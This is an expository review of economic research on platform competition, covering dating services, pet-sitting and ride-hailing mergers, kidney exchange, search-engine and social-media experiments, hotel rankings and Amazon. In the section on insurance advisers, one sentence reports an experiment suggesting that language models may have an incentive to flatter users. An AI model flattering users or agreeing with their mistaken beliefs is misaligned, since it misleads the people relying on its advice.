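Suppose a dating service charges $20 a month and matches 10 per cent of its users each month. The average user stays for ten months and pays $200. If the service matched 50 per cent each month, the average user would stay for two months and pay $40.

If users can see match rates, the faster service can earn as much per user as the slower one by charging $100 a month. Users would still prefer it, because they would pay the same $200 in total and find a partner eight months sooner. It could also charge more. If a user values a match at $300 and the evenings she spends searching at $10 a month, she would pay up to $20 a month for the slow service and up to $140 a month, or $280 in total, for the fast one. A service with a visible match rate therefore earns more by matching people quickly, even if it has no rival.

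If users can't see match rates, they pay the same monthly fee whichever method the service uses, so the service earns five times as much by matching them slowly. Users who expect this will pay no more than $20 a month. The service then earns $200 per user instead of $280, but switching to the faster method at that fee would cut this to $40.

A rival service doesn't solve the problem if its match rate is just as hard to see. Competition would lower the monthly fee, which would reduce the gain from delaying a match (the monthly profit margin times the eight extra months). If the fee only just covered the cost of serving a user, the services would gain nothing by delaying matches, but they would also have no reason to pay for better technology.

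A user can get some idea of a service's speed from her own results. After four months, about 6 per cent of the fast service's users would still be unmatched, compared with 66 per cent of the slow one's. But someone who is still unmatched may blame her own profile, and someone who has found a partner may never need a dating service again. Charging per match instead of per month would remove the service's reason to delay, but it would have to know when users had matched, and couples could avoid the fee by not reporting it.

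Wu, Zhang and Padmanabhan (2018), in *Matchmaker competition and technology provision*, analyse when matchmakers offer more or less effective services. They note that matchmakers often advertise their technology but may gain from matching clients poorly, because those clients stay longer and pay more fees. Their model includes network effects and users who act strategically.

Network effects can make slow matching look attractive to users. Suppose two services each gain 100 members a month, and members leave once matched. The service that matches 10 per cent of its members a month will have about 1,000 at any time, while the one that matches 50 per cent will have 200. A newcomer who judges the services by their number of profiles would choose the slower one.

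### Sorting people by price

Matchmakers can also compete over who joins. In *Competing Matchmaking* (Damiano and Li, 2008), matchmakers use fees to sort people into separate markets. The model assumes that people who are better partners themselves gain more from having a better partner, so total match value is highest when people of similar quality meet.

For example, suppose each side of a dating market has 10 people of type 10, 20 of type 4 and 10 of type 1. Each partner values a match, in dollars, at the product of their two types. Two services each match their members at random. If one company owns both, it earns most by charging $76 for the first and $16 for the second. Type 10s join the first, type 4s join the second, and type 1s stay out.

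These fees wouldn't last if rivals owned the two services. The second service earns $320 from each side. If it charged $77 instead, type 10s might take the higher fee as a sign that the best partners would now be there, and it could earn $770. The first service could remove this incentive by cutting its own fee to $32. But a partner of type 10 is worth $40 to a type 4, who would then gain $8 by joining the first service, so it would no longer be exclusive.

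The table compares the single owner with two rivals whose fees have fallen far enough for every type 4 to join the first service. The rivals' fees are only illustrative.

| For each side of the market | One owner | Two rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the first service | Type 10 | Types 10 and 4 |
| Members of the second service | Type 4 | Type 1 |
| Fees | $76 and $16 | $21 and $1 |
| People served | 30 | 40 |
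| Total match value | $1,320 | $1,090 |
| Total fees | $1,080 | $640 |
| Users' net gain | $240 | $450 |

Damiano and Li show that price competition makes the high-quality market less exclusive than it should be, and that two rivals can produce less total match value than a monopolist even though they serve more people. Users can still gain if fees fall by more than match value does, as in this example, where the matchmakers bear the loss.

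### Attracting users by restricting choice

In an article for Competition Policy International, Halaburda and Piskorski observe that in some markets, services that restrict choice by showing members fewer candidates charge higher prices than those that don't. But they point out that Facebook would not last long if it let its members interact with only a few others.

*Competing by Restricting Choice* (Halaburda, Piskorski and Yildirim, 2018) models online dating. More candidates give each person a better chance of finding someone she likes, but they also give the people she likes more alternatives to her. People weigh these effects differently, depending on how content they would be without a match.

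Suppose a service that shows few candidates gives each member an 80 per cent chance of a match worth $60, while one that shows many gives a 50 per cent chance of a match worth $80. Someone for whom staying single is worth $10 can expect $50 from the first and $45 from the second, so she would pay up to $5 more for the service with less choice. Someone for whom staying single is worth $50 can expect $58 and $65, so he prefers the service with more choice.

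The people who most want a match therefore join the restricted service, and they are less likely to turn one another down. If this raises the chance of a match there from 80 to 90 per cent, the first person would pay $10 more to join. Both services can survive because each suits a different group. The gains go to people with poor alternatives and to the restricted service, which charges them more.

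A service that shows five profiles a day might therefore be helping its members or delaying their matches. Knowing what share of members find a partner each month would help to tell which.

### The merger of two pet-sitting platforms

Rover and DogVacay were the two largest American platforms for finding a pet-sitter. Rover announced in March 2017 that it was buying DogVacay, and had closed DogVacay's site by early July. In *Dog Eat Dog*, Farronato, Fong and Fradkin (2022) used records of requests, bookings and reviews from both platforms, before and after the merger, to study overnight dog boarding. Rover had been handling about 25 per cent more of this business than DogVacay.

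Their model weighs the benefit of a larger network against the loss of variety. Users' tastes lie along a Hotelling line, and a user loses 1 if she has to use a platform at the opposite end from her taste. Let s be Rover's share of users before the merger, and v(s) the value of a platform that has a share s. Leaving prices aside, the merger changes the average user's utility by

[v(1) − s × v(s) − (1 − s) × v(1 − s)] − s(1 − s).

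The part in square brackets is the gain from a larger network, and the last term is the loss to people who must use a platform that suits them less. If v rises in a straight line, and a platform with all the users is worth g more than an empty one, the change becomes

(2g − 1) × s(1 − s).

The merger then helps the average user only if g is more than one-half. The change is largest where the two platforms had equal shares, so a benefit should be easiest to see there.

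Farronato and colleagues grouped American zip codes by Rover's share of business in 2016. They compared areas where its share was below 80 per cent with similar areas where it was higher and the merger therefore changed less. After the merger, people who had used only Rover made about 26 per cent more bookings where its share had been below 20 per cent, and about 17 per cent more where it had been between 20 and 60 per cent. They booked more because they made more requests, not because a larger share of their requests succeeded.

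DogVacay's customers made at least 10 per cent fewer bookings than Rover customers whose choice of sitters had grown by a similar amount, and the share of their requests that led to a booking was at least 4 percentage points lower.

These effects roughly cancelled out. Total bookings may have risen slightly where the two platforms had been about equal, but the increase was not statistically significant. The share of requests that led to a booking fell by 3.5 percentage points where Rover had been smallest. Newcomers to pet-sitting platforms were no better off, so the result doesn't depend only on DogVacay users' attachment to a familiar site. Farronato and colleagues conclude in the study's 2024 journal version that users were not substantially better off with one platform than with two.

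About half of bookings in 2016 were between an owner and a sitter who had dealt with each other before. DogVacay customers booked more on Rover if their last sitter had moved there too, which suggests some customers whose sitter hadn't moved couldn't find another they trusted. Other owners and sitters may have started dealing privately to avoid a commission of about 20 per cent, so the fall in bookings may overstate how much DogVacay's customers lost.

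Rover didn't raise its commission sharply after the merger, so the study mainly compares the benefit of a larger network with the loss of a platform that some people preferred. It covers only the first few months. Rover also still competed with kennels and dog hotels, which may have helped keep its commission down.

### Ride-hailing in New York

Ride-hailing customers usually care more about getting a nearby driver than a particular one. This makes market thickness more valuable, because a passenger on one app can't be matched with a nearby driver on another.

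In *Competing Platforms and Transport Equilibrium*, Rosaia (2024) measured the losses from this separation for two large platforms in New York. For two months in 2019, software queried both companies' systems every few seconds from a grid of points across much of the city, recording prices, waiting times and the positions of idle drivers. One platform had about three-quarters of the trips.

Drivers carried passengers for only 53 per cent of their working time. Some empty driving is unavoidable because many more people travel into Midtown in the morning than leave it. But drivers were available on both apps at once for less than 5 per cent of their idle time, even though about half of them worked for both companies in July 2019.

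Rosaia used these data to estimate a model of the market and simulate alternatives. In the final 2025 version of the paper, Rosaia estimates that fragmentation and the companies' market power together cost society $176 million a year and waste 21 per cent of the traffic that drivers generate. The table shows two possible remedies.

| Estimated change | Merger | Rivals that share idle drivers |
|---|---|---|
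| Traffic | −8% | −6% |
| Riders' annual surplus | −$77 million | +$63 million |

Both remedies, a merger and driver sharing, put the drivers into a single pool, but the merged company raises prices by 4 per cent. In the 2024 draft, waiting times fall by about a tenth either way, and the companies' annual profits rise by $155 million after a merger and by $43 million if they share drivers. Riders therefore lose from a merger even though the service gets faster.

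The draft also shows that a merger's effects vary with density. Pooling drivers improves efficiency most on the edges of the city, where passengers often wait for a distant car. In southern Manhattan, where waits are already short, a merger saves less time and raises prices more.

Nobody has observed either remedy in this market, and the result of the simulated merger depends on how fully the companies exploit their market power. Rosaia infers from their prices that they charge less than would maximise profit. If a merged company maximised profit, total welfare in the draft's simulation would fall by as much as $295 million a year. The simulation also lets riders keep choosing between the two apps, so unlike DogVacay's customers, they don't lose a service they preferred. *Mergers Between On-Demand Service Platforms* studies the same trade-off in a theoretical model of two platforms whose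 independent workers can serve each other's customers after a merger.

### Kidney exchange

Some patients who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but isn't biologically compatible. In a kidney exchange, such patients swap donors. National platforms arrange swaps among many hospitals, but hospitals can also arrange swaps among their own patients.

In *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange*, Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues (2019) combined records of all American kidney exchange transplants between 2008 and 2014 with records from the three largest platforms. They found that 62 per cent of the transplants came from exchanges within individual hospitals, outside those platforms.

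Patients with type O blood can receive only type O kidneys, so a type O kidney that goes to a patient with another blood type usually means one fewer transplant for a type O patient. In exchanges that hospitals ran internally, about 23 per cent of type O donors gave to patients with other blood types. On the largest platform only 6.5 per cent did, and about half of those donors gave to patients whose immune systems would reject most kidneys.

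A hospital can cause this waste while doing its best for its own patients. Suppose it has two pairs, each with a type A patient and a type O donor. If it swaps the donors itself, both patients get a transplant. If it submits the pairs to a platform, each patient has an 80 per cent chance of a match, so the hospital can expect only 1.6 transplants for its own patients. In a simple model, the two pairs would let the platform arrange four transplants in total, because their type O donors could help patients who are hard to match. Agarwal and colleagues' more realistic estimate is just under three.

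In the four-step argument, customers who leave push a service to improve. But hospitals that keep their easiest-to-match pairs off a platform make the platform worse for the patients who remain, and it can't fix this by matching better.

The cost of taking part also discourages hospitals. A transplant is worth more than $1 million to society, mostly in longer, healthier lives and lower medical costs, but the hospital receives only $100,000 to $160,000 for it. That payment has to cover the surgery, extra biological tests and the platform's fees. The largest platform charged about $10,000 a year plus $4,000 per transplant.

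Agarwal and colleagues estimate that fragmentation prevents at least 200 transplants a year, and probably closer to 500, compared with a current total of about 800. They propose rewarding hospitals for the additional transplants their patient-donor pairs make possible, together with subsidies or a requirement to take part.

They also estimate that the country could support two or three national platforms, each close to the most efficient size. Requiring hospitals to use a single platform would therefore add no transplants, and would remove the competition that might hold down its fees. Most of the fragmentation in this market comes from hospitals that act as their own small platforms, not from competition among the large ones.

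### Drivers and daters who use several services

Multi-homing, or using more than one platform, can make a market thicker without a merger. If every pet-sitter advertised on both Rover and DogVacay, an owner could reach all of them from either one. But only 7.6 per cent of sitters and 3.3 per cent of owners had made bookings on both, although those sitters handled 27 per cent of bookings. Farronato and colleagues expected the merger to bring larger benefits in areas where fewer sitters used both platforms, but found similar results in areas where more did.

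Passengers need a driver who is available at that moment, so it is not enough for drivers to work for two companies if they use only one app at a time. Rosaia reports that the apps often have to be open on the main screen to receive requests, so using both at once requires two phones or third-party software. The companies also pay bonuses for consecutive trips and give benefits to drivers who accept at least 85 per cent of requests. According to the simulation, the companies would earn more in total if they shared drivers, but each may still gain from keeping its drivers away from its rival.

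Some pooling has begun without a merger. In July 2026, Lyft (2026) announced that eligible riders in New York could be matched with licensed taxis through Curb, a rival ride-hailing service, as was already possible in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Curb's system combines ride requests into a single network. The arrangement gives Lyft's riders access to more drivers, but the simulated remedy would share all idle drivers between both platforms.

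Whether people can register with several services also affects which services survive. In *Chicken and Egg Competing Matchmakers*, Caillaud and Jullien analyse two matchmakers that compete on price. When people can join only one and pay only to register, there is an equilibrium in which one company takes the whole market and still makes a profit, and there are others in which profits are zero.

Daters who use two services have a wider choice of partners, but this can weaken a service that restricts choice. If its members also have profiles on a larger service, the few people it introduces to each member have many other candidates and may be more likely to say no.

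Multi-homing also reduces what a matchmaker gains by delaying matches. Suppose a dater pays $20 a month to each of two services and cancels both when either finds her a partner. If both match 10 per cent of users a month, each earns about $105 from her. If one service raised its match rate to 50 per cent, it would earn $36, so it earns $69 more by matching slowly, compared with $160 more when she used only one service. If the rival matches 50 per cent, the gain from matching slowly is only about $10. Each service still earns more by delaying as long as she keeps both subscriptions, but she can compare how many dates each finds for the same profile and cancel the slower one.

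## Controlled experiments with users

Most people use only one search engine, so few compare them. Google handles about 90 per cent of web searches worldwide and argues that its rivals are only a click away. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment to find out why so few people switch.

### Google users who tried Bing

In spring 2024, Allcott and colleagues recruited American computer users through Prolific, a company that pays people to take online surveys. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. The analysis covers 1,461 people who kept the extension for two months, 96 per cent of whom had been using Google. The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to four groups. The table shows what share of its searches each group made on Microsoft's Bing by the end.

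| Group | What the researchers did | Share of searches on Bing |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Explained how to change bookmarks | 1% |
| Active choice | Asked which search engine they wanted and helped them set it | 2.5% |
| Paid trial | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose | 22% |
| Changed default | Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, then left them alone | 40% |

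Asking Google users to choose a search engine made almost no difference, with only 1.2 per cent switching to Bing. In the 2025 version of the paper, Allcott and colleagues had reported that Bing's share rose by 1.1 percentage points.

Payment had a much larger effect. During the two-week trial, paying people $1 raised Bing's share to 31 per cent, $10 to 64 per cent, and $25 to only 74 per cent. Many people therefore hardly cared which search engine they used, while others strongly preferred Google. A third of those who switched for $10 chose to keep Bing after the payments ended.

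In the changed-default group, 81 per cent accepted the offer. Among those who complied, Bing's share of searches fell from 100 per cent to 66 per cent after a week and 46 per cent after two months. When the researchers asked those still using Bing why they had stayed, 38 per cent said they preferred it, while 42 per cent said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort.

### Switching costs, mistaken beliefs and inattention

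The active-choice group had help with the settings, but only slightly more of them used Bing than in the control group. The effort of changing a setting therefore explains very little of why people stay on Google. In the researchers' model, this switching cost is less than one cent per two weeks.

The paid-trial group faced the same choice as the active-choice group, but after two weeks of using Bing, so the gap between 22 and 2.5 per cent is the effect of that experience. Most of those who stayed with Bing said it was better than they had expected, and more than half said they had got used to it. Some of the effect may therefore come from habit rather than from correcting a mistaken belief.

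People in the changed-default group also tried Bing, but nobody later asked them to choose. Many more of them stayed with Bing, which suggests that some would have gone back to Google if asked. An estimated 34 per cent of users in the model never reconsider their search engine.

Let φ be that share, and let S be the share of people who would choose Bing if they knew how good it was and had to decide. Since the switching cost is close to zero, Bing's share among informed users is roughly

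(1 − φ) × S if Google is the default, and φ + (1 − φ) × S if Bing is.

For users of Google's Chrome browser, S is about 18 per cent. Even if they all knew Bing's quality, only about 12 per cent would use it while Google remained the default. Making Bing the default would raise that share to about 46 per cent without changing anyone's opinion of either search engine.

In Hovenkamp's model of defaults, the obstacle is a switching cost. In this experiment, many people who would willingly have switched never thought about it, and others stayed because they had never tried the alternative. A rival can't win either kind of user just by improving its service.

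### What better choices would be worth

Allcott and colleagues used the model to simulate the American desktop market. Removing all three obstacles would raise Bing's share from 11 to 24 per cent, so Google would still have about three-quarters of the market. The average user would gain about $6 a year.

Users would get 92 per cent of this gain if everyone had to choose a search engine but kept their present beliefs, even though Google's share would rise slightly. Microsoft's Edge browser uses Bing by default, and many people who have never changed that setting prefer Google. In the experiment, asking Bing users to choose raised Google's share of their searches from about 4 to 18 per cent.

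A policy that weakens the leading company can also hurt users. Making Bing the default on every browser would cut Google's share by 39 percentage points, but it would cost the average user $73 a year because so many people who prefer Google would stay with Bing. If browsers instead started with Bing and asked people to choose after two weeks, Google would lose about 15 points and users would be about as well off as before.

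The simulations also suggest that requiring Google to share its search data would have little effect. The researchers estimate from Bing's records that access to Google's data would raise the share of searches in which people click the top result from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent. Bing would gain almost no users, partly because people who never try it wouldn't notice the improvement. This estimate rests on stronger assumptions than the experimental results, because it relies on new search terms and leaves out other advantages of size, such as spreading the cost of indexing the web over more searches.

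### Do people leave when a service gets worse?

The extension also made Bing worse for some of those who took the $10 by reversing the order of the ordinary results on each page, so that the least relevant came first. Clicks on the top result fell from about 24 to 8 per cent of searches, and users rated Bing's results lower. They rated its links about as poorly as Google users had expected them to be before trying Bing, so those expectations had been well below Bing's normal quality.

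The four-step argument holds only if users notice a decline and leave because of it. These users noticed, but the evidence that they left is weak. After the trial, Bing's share was 3.4 percentage points lower among people who had seen the reversed results. That difference could be due to chance, but the true effect could also be as large as 9 points. Removing most of Bing's adverts did not measurably increase its share, although in the simplest models platforms win users by showing fewer adverts than their rivals.

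An experiment at Pandora, an American internet radio service, gives a more precise measure because it was so large. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine groups for 21 months. The group with the most adverts heard more than twice as many as the group with the fewest. People listened less as the number of adverts rose, and some switched to Pandora's subscription without adverts, which still earned the company money.

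Over 21 months, listeners were three times as sensitive to the number of adverts as a one-month test would have suggested, according to a summary from the Toulouse School of Economics (TSE, 2019). This difference can change which policy looks profitable. Suppose a radio service plays 10 per cent more adverts, and a one-month test finds that people listen 4 per cent less. Advertising revenue appears to rise by almost 6 per cent. If listening eventually falls by three times as much, or 12 per cent, revenue falls by about 3 per cent. A company that relied on the short test would make its service worse and lose money.

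Users of social media may be less sensitive to adverts. De Frahan, Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, found that people on Facebook and Instagram respond little to the number of adverts, but that offering them money to spend less time there had a substantial effect. One possible reason is that a radio advert interrupts the music, whereas someone on Instagram can scroll past an advert in a second.

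### Where users go when an app disappears

Aridor (2025), in *Measuring Substitution Patterns in the Attention Economy*, installed software on participants' Android phones to block either Instagram or YouTube, then recorded how they spent their time. Participants turned to several kinds of app and spent substantially more time away from their devices.

Some of the changes lasted. People who had lost Instagram for two weeks used it less after they got it back, and those who had lost YouTube kept spending more time on apps they had installed during the block. As with Bing, a temporary forced change affected later behaviour, so people's earlier use partly reflected habit.

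The experiment shows that Instagram competes for time with many things other than social networks, but not how many people would leave if Instagram got slightly worse. A block cuts off everyone, including devoted users, who may spend the time differently from the users close to leaving, whom a company has to worry about losing.

### Students who would pay for everyone to leave

People may also stay on a platform that makes them worse off. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with American college students who used TikTok or Instagram. They asked about three ways of giving up an app for four weeks:

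1. How much would you need to be paid to deactivate your account if other students kept theirs?
2. How much would you need if all the other participating students at your university had been asked to deactivate theirs too?
3. Would you pay, or need to be paid, for all participating students to deactivate their accounts, including you?

The students had a reason to answer truthfully. In the first part, a computer would pick a payment, and a selected student would receive it for leaving only if it was at least as much as she had said she needed. If she was willing to leave for $50 but asked for $80, she might miss an offer of $60.

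| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed if others had been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay something for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

Let u(1, X) be a student's utility when she and a share X of the other students use the app, and u(0, X) her utility when they use it but she doesn't. The first question measures u(1, X) − u(0, X), and the third measures u(1, X) − u(0, 0).

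Suppose a student is $10 worse off when everyone on campus uses an app than when nobody does, and $60 worse off when everyone but her uses it. She would have to be paid $50 to quit on her own, but she would pay up to $10 for everyone to quit. Her choice to keep using the app shows only that being left out would be worse for her.

In the earlier example of a better social network, users stayed where they were because each was waiting for the others to move. The answers to the second question suggest that this waiting is only part of the problem. Students wanted less money to leave if others had also been asked to, but about 70 per cent still wanted some. If they all agreed to quit, many would therefore be tempted to go back. Bursztyn and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by using the app whatever the others do, although many would prefer that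 nobody used it.

A rival app would not necessarily help, because students could feel left out of that one too. The policy brief *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can gain users by making life worse for people who stay away. For example, TikTok hides comments from people without an account. Competition for users could encourage such features as well as better service.

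### How far the result can be trusted

The shared deactivation never happened, because the researchers had said they would carry it out at a university only if they recruited two-thirds of its students, which they never did. In the Instagram study, participants put the chance of it happening at 45 per cent on average, and those who thought it more likely did not value the app's existence any more highly. Still, a student who doubts that a choice will take effect has less reason to think hard about it.

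The questions also used different scales. Students could say they would pay for everyone to leave, but not that they would pay to leave alone, since they could do that for free. This could have made the first valuation look higher than the third. Bursztyn and colleagues checked by assuming that everyone who needed no payment to leave alone would have paid $210. The average payment needed to leave alone was still positive, at $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram.

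To test whether a general dislike of technology companies might explain the results, the researchers repeated the study with map apps, which people can use without worrying about what their friends are doing. On average, students would have needed payment to give up these apps even if other students did the same, and only 5 per cent said they would prefer a world without them.

Selection bias is harder to rule out. Only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to take part, and most participants were women. Among Instagram users, 39 per cent of those who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57 per cent of those who agreed. The average for all students is therefore probably less negative than the average for the sample.

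The result is also weaker for Instagram than the averages suggest. Fewer than half of its users would pay for everyone to leave, and the median user would need to be paid about $10. The order of the apps reversed when the researchers asked about a world without each one, which 57 per cent of Instagram users preferred, compared with only 33 per cent of TikTok users. It is therefore hard to say which app serves its users worse, but by both measures, many people use an app they would rather did not exist. Some of the researchers have since founded Nomo, a company that encourages groups to take breaks from social media together.

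Among users who wanted their app gone, the most common main reason for staying was fear of missing out, given by 76 per cent on Instagram and 40 per cent on TikTok. Only 11 and 16 per cent, respectively, stayed mainly for information, and even fewer mentioned convenience.

### Engagement and what people say they want

People may also use an app more than they want to for reasons unrelated to their friends. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song paid some participants to use social media less for a limited time. Those participants continued to use it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly a habit. Others received a tool for limiting their future screen time and used it to cut back substantially. From these results, the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use.

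This supports the assumption in Kleinberg and colleagues' model that impulses the user would not endorse can lengthen a visit. Some of the remaining 69 per cent of time spent may be valuable, and some may come from the fear of missing out that the student experiment found, so the result does not mean that people would be better off without that 69 per cent.

Improving what people see on a platform can reduce how long they stay. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People spent less time on the sites and saw fewer adverts. Their own posts also became less toxic, which would benefit other users. A platform funded by adverts would have to give up some revenue to provide that benefit.

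Shorter visits don't prove that users were better off, so it helps to ask them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected with the newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. The algorithm favoured posts likely to get a reaction, and the tweets it selected expressed more anger and more hostility towards political opponents. Users did not prefer the political tweets it selected.

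Ranking tweets by what people said they wanted reduced the anger and hostility in the tweets they saw. But it may also have shown them fewer tweets from the other side of politics, a change they might not endorse on reflection. Asking users what they want gives a platform different information from watching what they click, but neither fully measures their informed judgement.

### How far a ranking can steer clicks

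The order in which a platform shows results affects even users who know what they want. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) separated the effect of a search result's position from that of its quality by randomly changing the order of results while people searched as usual. Their browser extension recorded about 57,000 clicks, almost all on Google, by 85 people over five months.

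Google's first result normally received 43 per cent of clicks. When the extension swapped it with the second, its share fell to 24 per cent. Moving it to third place cut its clicks by more than half. If people had chosen according to fixed preferences, the order would have made no difference.

The quality of the results mattered too. When the extension moved Google's second or third result into first place, that result got fewer clicks than Google's original first choice did in the same position. But even a small change of order redirected many users.

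Adverts and shopping boxes, which show products with pictures and prices, added to the effect. Shopping boxes appeared in about 3 per cent of the searches. In those searches, adverts, a box and a drop of one place together reduced clicks on the first result by 66 per cent. The European Commission's case against Google over its shopping service concerned a similar combination.

Participants in an initial test showed no sign of noticing the changes. This matters because, in the earlier example of the two kettles, rival sites stop steering only if enough customers notice. In the Bing experiment, reversing the whole page lowered people's ratings. Swapping two good results may be much harder to detect, yet it moves enough clicks to be worth paying for. The experiment recorded where users clicked but not whether they found what they needed, so it did not measure whether they ended up with something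 worse.

### Advisers who agree with their customers

An adviser who recommends one product can steer customers even more than a search page that shows ten results. In *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) sent people posing as customers to life-insurance agents in India. The agents overwhelmingly recommended unsuitable policies that paid them high commissions, even though a better alternative was available.

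The agents also tended to go along with what customers already believed, even when those beliefs were wrong. An agent who wants a sale has a reason to agree with the customer, and so does any rival. Competition for the sale can therefore reward agreement instead of good advice, unless the customer can tell the difference. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment suggested that language models may have a similar incentive to flatter their users.

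A new rule requiring agents to disclose their commission on one kind of policy did not solve the problem, because they then recommended other high-commission policies that the rule did not cover. In the kettle example, a label made rival sites stop steering, but the maker had no unlabelled product to promote instead.

### Time, volunteers and rivals

Most of these experiments lasted for weeks, which may be too short to observe users leaving. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a second Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users over 18 months. The effect of adverts on listening took more than a year to settle, while the effect on subscriptions settled in less than six months. A short experiment can therefore measure one response fairly accurately and seriously understate another.

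Long experiments usually need a company's cooperation, which can come with conditions. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* acknowledges that Pandora let the researchers publish their scientific results, but that the researchers agreed not to discuss what the results implied for the company's policies. Microsoft supplied search records for the Bing study. Three of that study's five authors had previously worked at Microsoft Research, and another had been a consultant for Google in litigation.

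Volunteers may also behave differently from other users. People who take surveys for money may be unusually willing to change search engine for $1. Two-thirds of the Bing users in the sample said they used it partly for its rewards, which are worth up to $10 a month. Allcott and colleagues reached similar conclusions after adjusting their results to match the age, income and education of American computer users, but this adjustment can't correct for differences they didn't measure. They also studied only desktop computers, and changing search engine may be harder on a phone. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recruited people they trusted through personal contacts, so their sample is less likely to be typical.

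An experiment that changes one service for a few hundred people gives its rivals no reason to respond. If Bing gained millions of users, Google might show fewer adverts or redesign its results to win them back. Allcott and colleagues expect such responses to make the changes in market share smaller than they predict, and word of mouth to make them larger.

Some questions depend mainly on how rival platforms respond. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, competition harms users because each platform makes itself more addictive to take time from the others. Blocking one app for two weeks can show where its users spend that time instead, but the other apps keep the same design. Researchers would have to follow a market that a real competitor entered or left to see whether the other apps became more addictive.

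## Market data and court records on search, shopping, travel and social media

Rivals can respond to one another in real markets, unlike in most experiments. To separate a rival's effect from other changes, researchers usually follow the same hotel or product over time, compare two countries, or estimate what would have happened without the rival.

### Hotels that charge less elsewhere

Booking.com and Expedia usually charge hotels a basic commission of 10 to 15 per cent on each booking. A hotel that sells a room for €100 through one of these sites and pays a 15 per cent commission keeps €85. If it sells the same room for €90 on its own website, the guest saves €10 and the hotel earns €5 more, but the booking site loses its €15 commission. Many sites used to forbid such discounts in their contracts, but several European countries have since banned those clauses.

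Hunold, Kesler and Laitenberger (2018), in *Hotel Rankings of Online Travel Agents, Channel Pricing, and Consumer Protection*, tested whether the sites also discourage discounts by moving hotels down their lists. From July 2016 to January 2017, they recorded daily search results for 250 cities in 13 countries, mostly in Europe. They compared prices for more than 18,000 hotels across the two sites and the hotels' own websites, then measured how a hotel's position changed with its prices elsewhere.

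When the price on Booking.com was 10 per cent above the hotel's own, the hotel appeared about one place lower. On Expedia, it appeared about three places lower with the same gap, and about four places lower with a similar gap between Expedia and Booking.com. These shifts are small, since the average position in the lists was below 100th. But under a second method, which concentrates on the top ten places, a 10 per cent gap on Booking.com hurt a hotel's ranking as much as losing 0.3 points out of 10 in guest ratings.

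Paying the site more had a much larger effect. Hotels ranked about 75 places higher on Booking.com while they were in a programme that charges extra commission, although other things may have changed when they joined.

The sites may be punishing discounts unintentionally. A hotel that is cheaper elsewhere gets fewer bookings through the site, so software that ranks hotels by expected commission would move it down without checking any other prices. Hunold and colleagues accounted for recent bookings but couldn't rule this out. Booking.com had promised competition authorities that it would not base its ranking directly on prices elsewhere. Either way, travellers see a ranking that depends partly on something unrelated to how well a hotel suits them.

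Rivalry between the sites is part of the problem, because each has a reason to demote hotels that offer a lower price on the other. If hotels respond by charging the same price everywhere, a new site with a lower commission can't attract guests with cheaper rooms. The study didn't measure how much travellers lost.

A price €100 higher on Booking.com moved a hotel up about five places in that site's ranking, while the same difference on Expedia moved it down about 12. Expedia may have had to work harder to please travellers because Booking.com handled more than 60 per cent of European bookings through such sites, but a comparison of two companies can't establish that.

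### Amazon's Buy Box and its own brands

Amazon chooses one seller's offer for the "Buy Box", the part of a product page that holds the purchase buttons. About 98 per cent of Amazon's sales go through this box. Sometimes Amazon features no offer and removes the buttons. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, accuses Amazon of doing this to deter sellers from charging less on other sites. Amazon says it is protecting customers from poor offers.

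Gleason, Zhang and Wilson (2026), in *Determinants and Effects of Buy Box Suppression on Amazon*, checked 17,754 products every hour for eight weeks in 2024. The chance that a product would lose its Buy Box in a given hour was normally about 0.08 per cent. It rose by 0.22 percentage points when Walmart's price was lower, by 4.3 points when the featured seller raised its price by at least 10 per cent, and by 4.8 points when that seller left and there was no good substitute. These results mostly support Amazon's explanation.

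These findings don't settle the FTC's accusation, because an effective threat rarely has to be carried out. Products that lost the Buy Box fell sharply in Amazon's search results, and their sales ranks were 12 per cent worse after two days. Sellers who expect this may already avoid lower prices elsewhere. Gleason and colleagues also collected their data five years after Amazon dropped an explicit rule against such prices and six months after the FTC sued. They found no change in prices on competing sites within two days of a suppression, but two days is a short time for sellers to respond.

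Amazon also sells products under its own brands, so it can gain by ranking those above its sellers' products. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, recorded 3,019 searches by 184 frequent shoppers. Amazon's brands appeared about six places higher than other products in the same search. Adjusting for differences in price, ratings, delivery and relevance reduced the gap to about four places. Sellers who paid for placement gained six to seven places.

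That gap doesn't prove that shoppers saw worse results. Amazon's brands were about 30 per cent cheaper than similar products, and the company can see clicks and purchases that outsiders can't. *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2025) reports a later experiment that hid Amazon's brands from shoppers. The shoppers bought similar products instead and were no more likely to visit other retailers.

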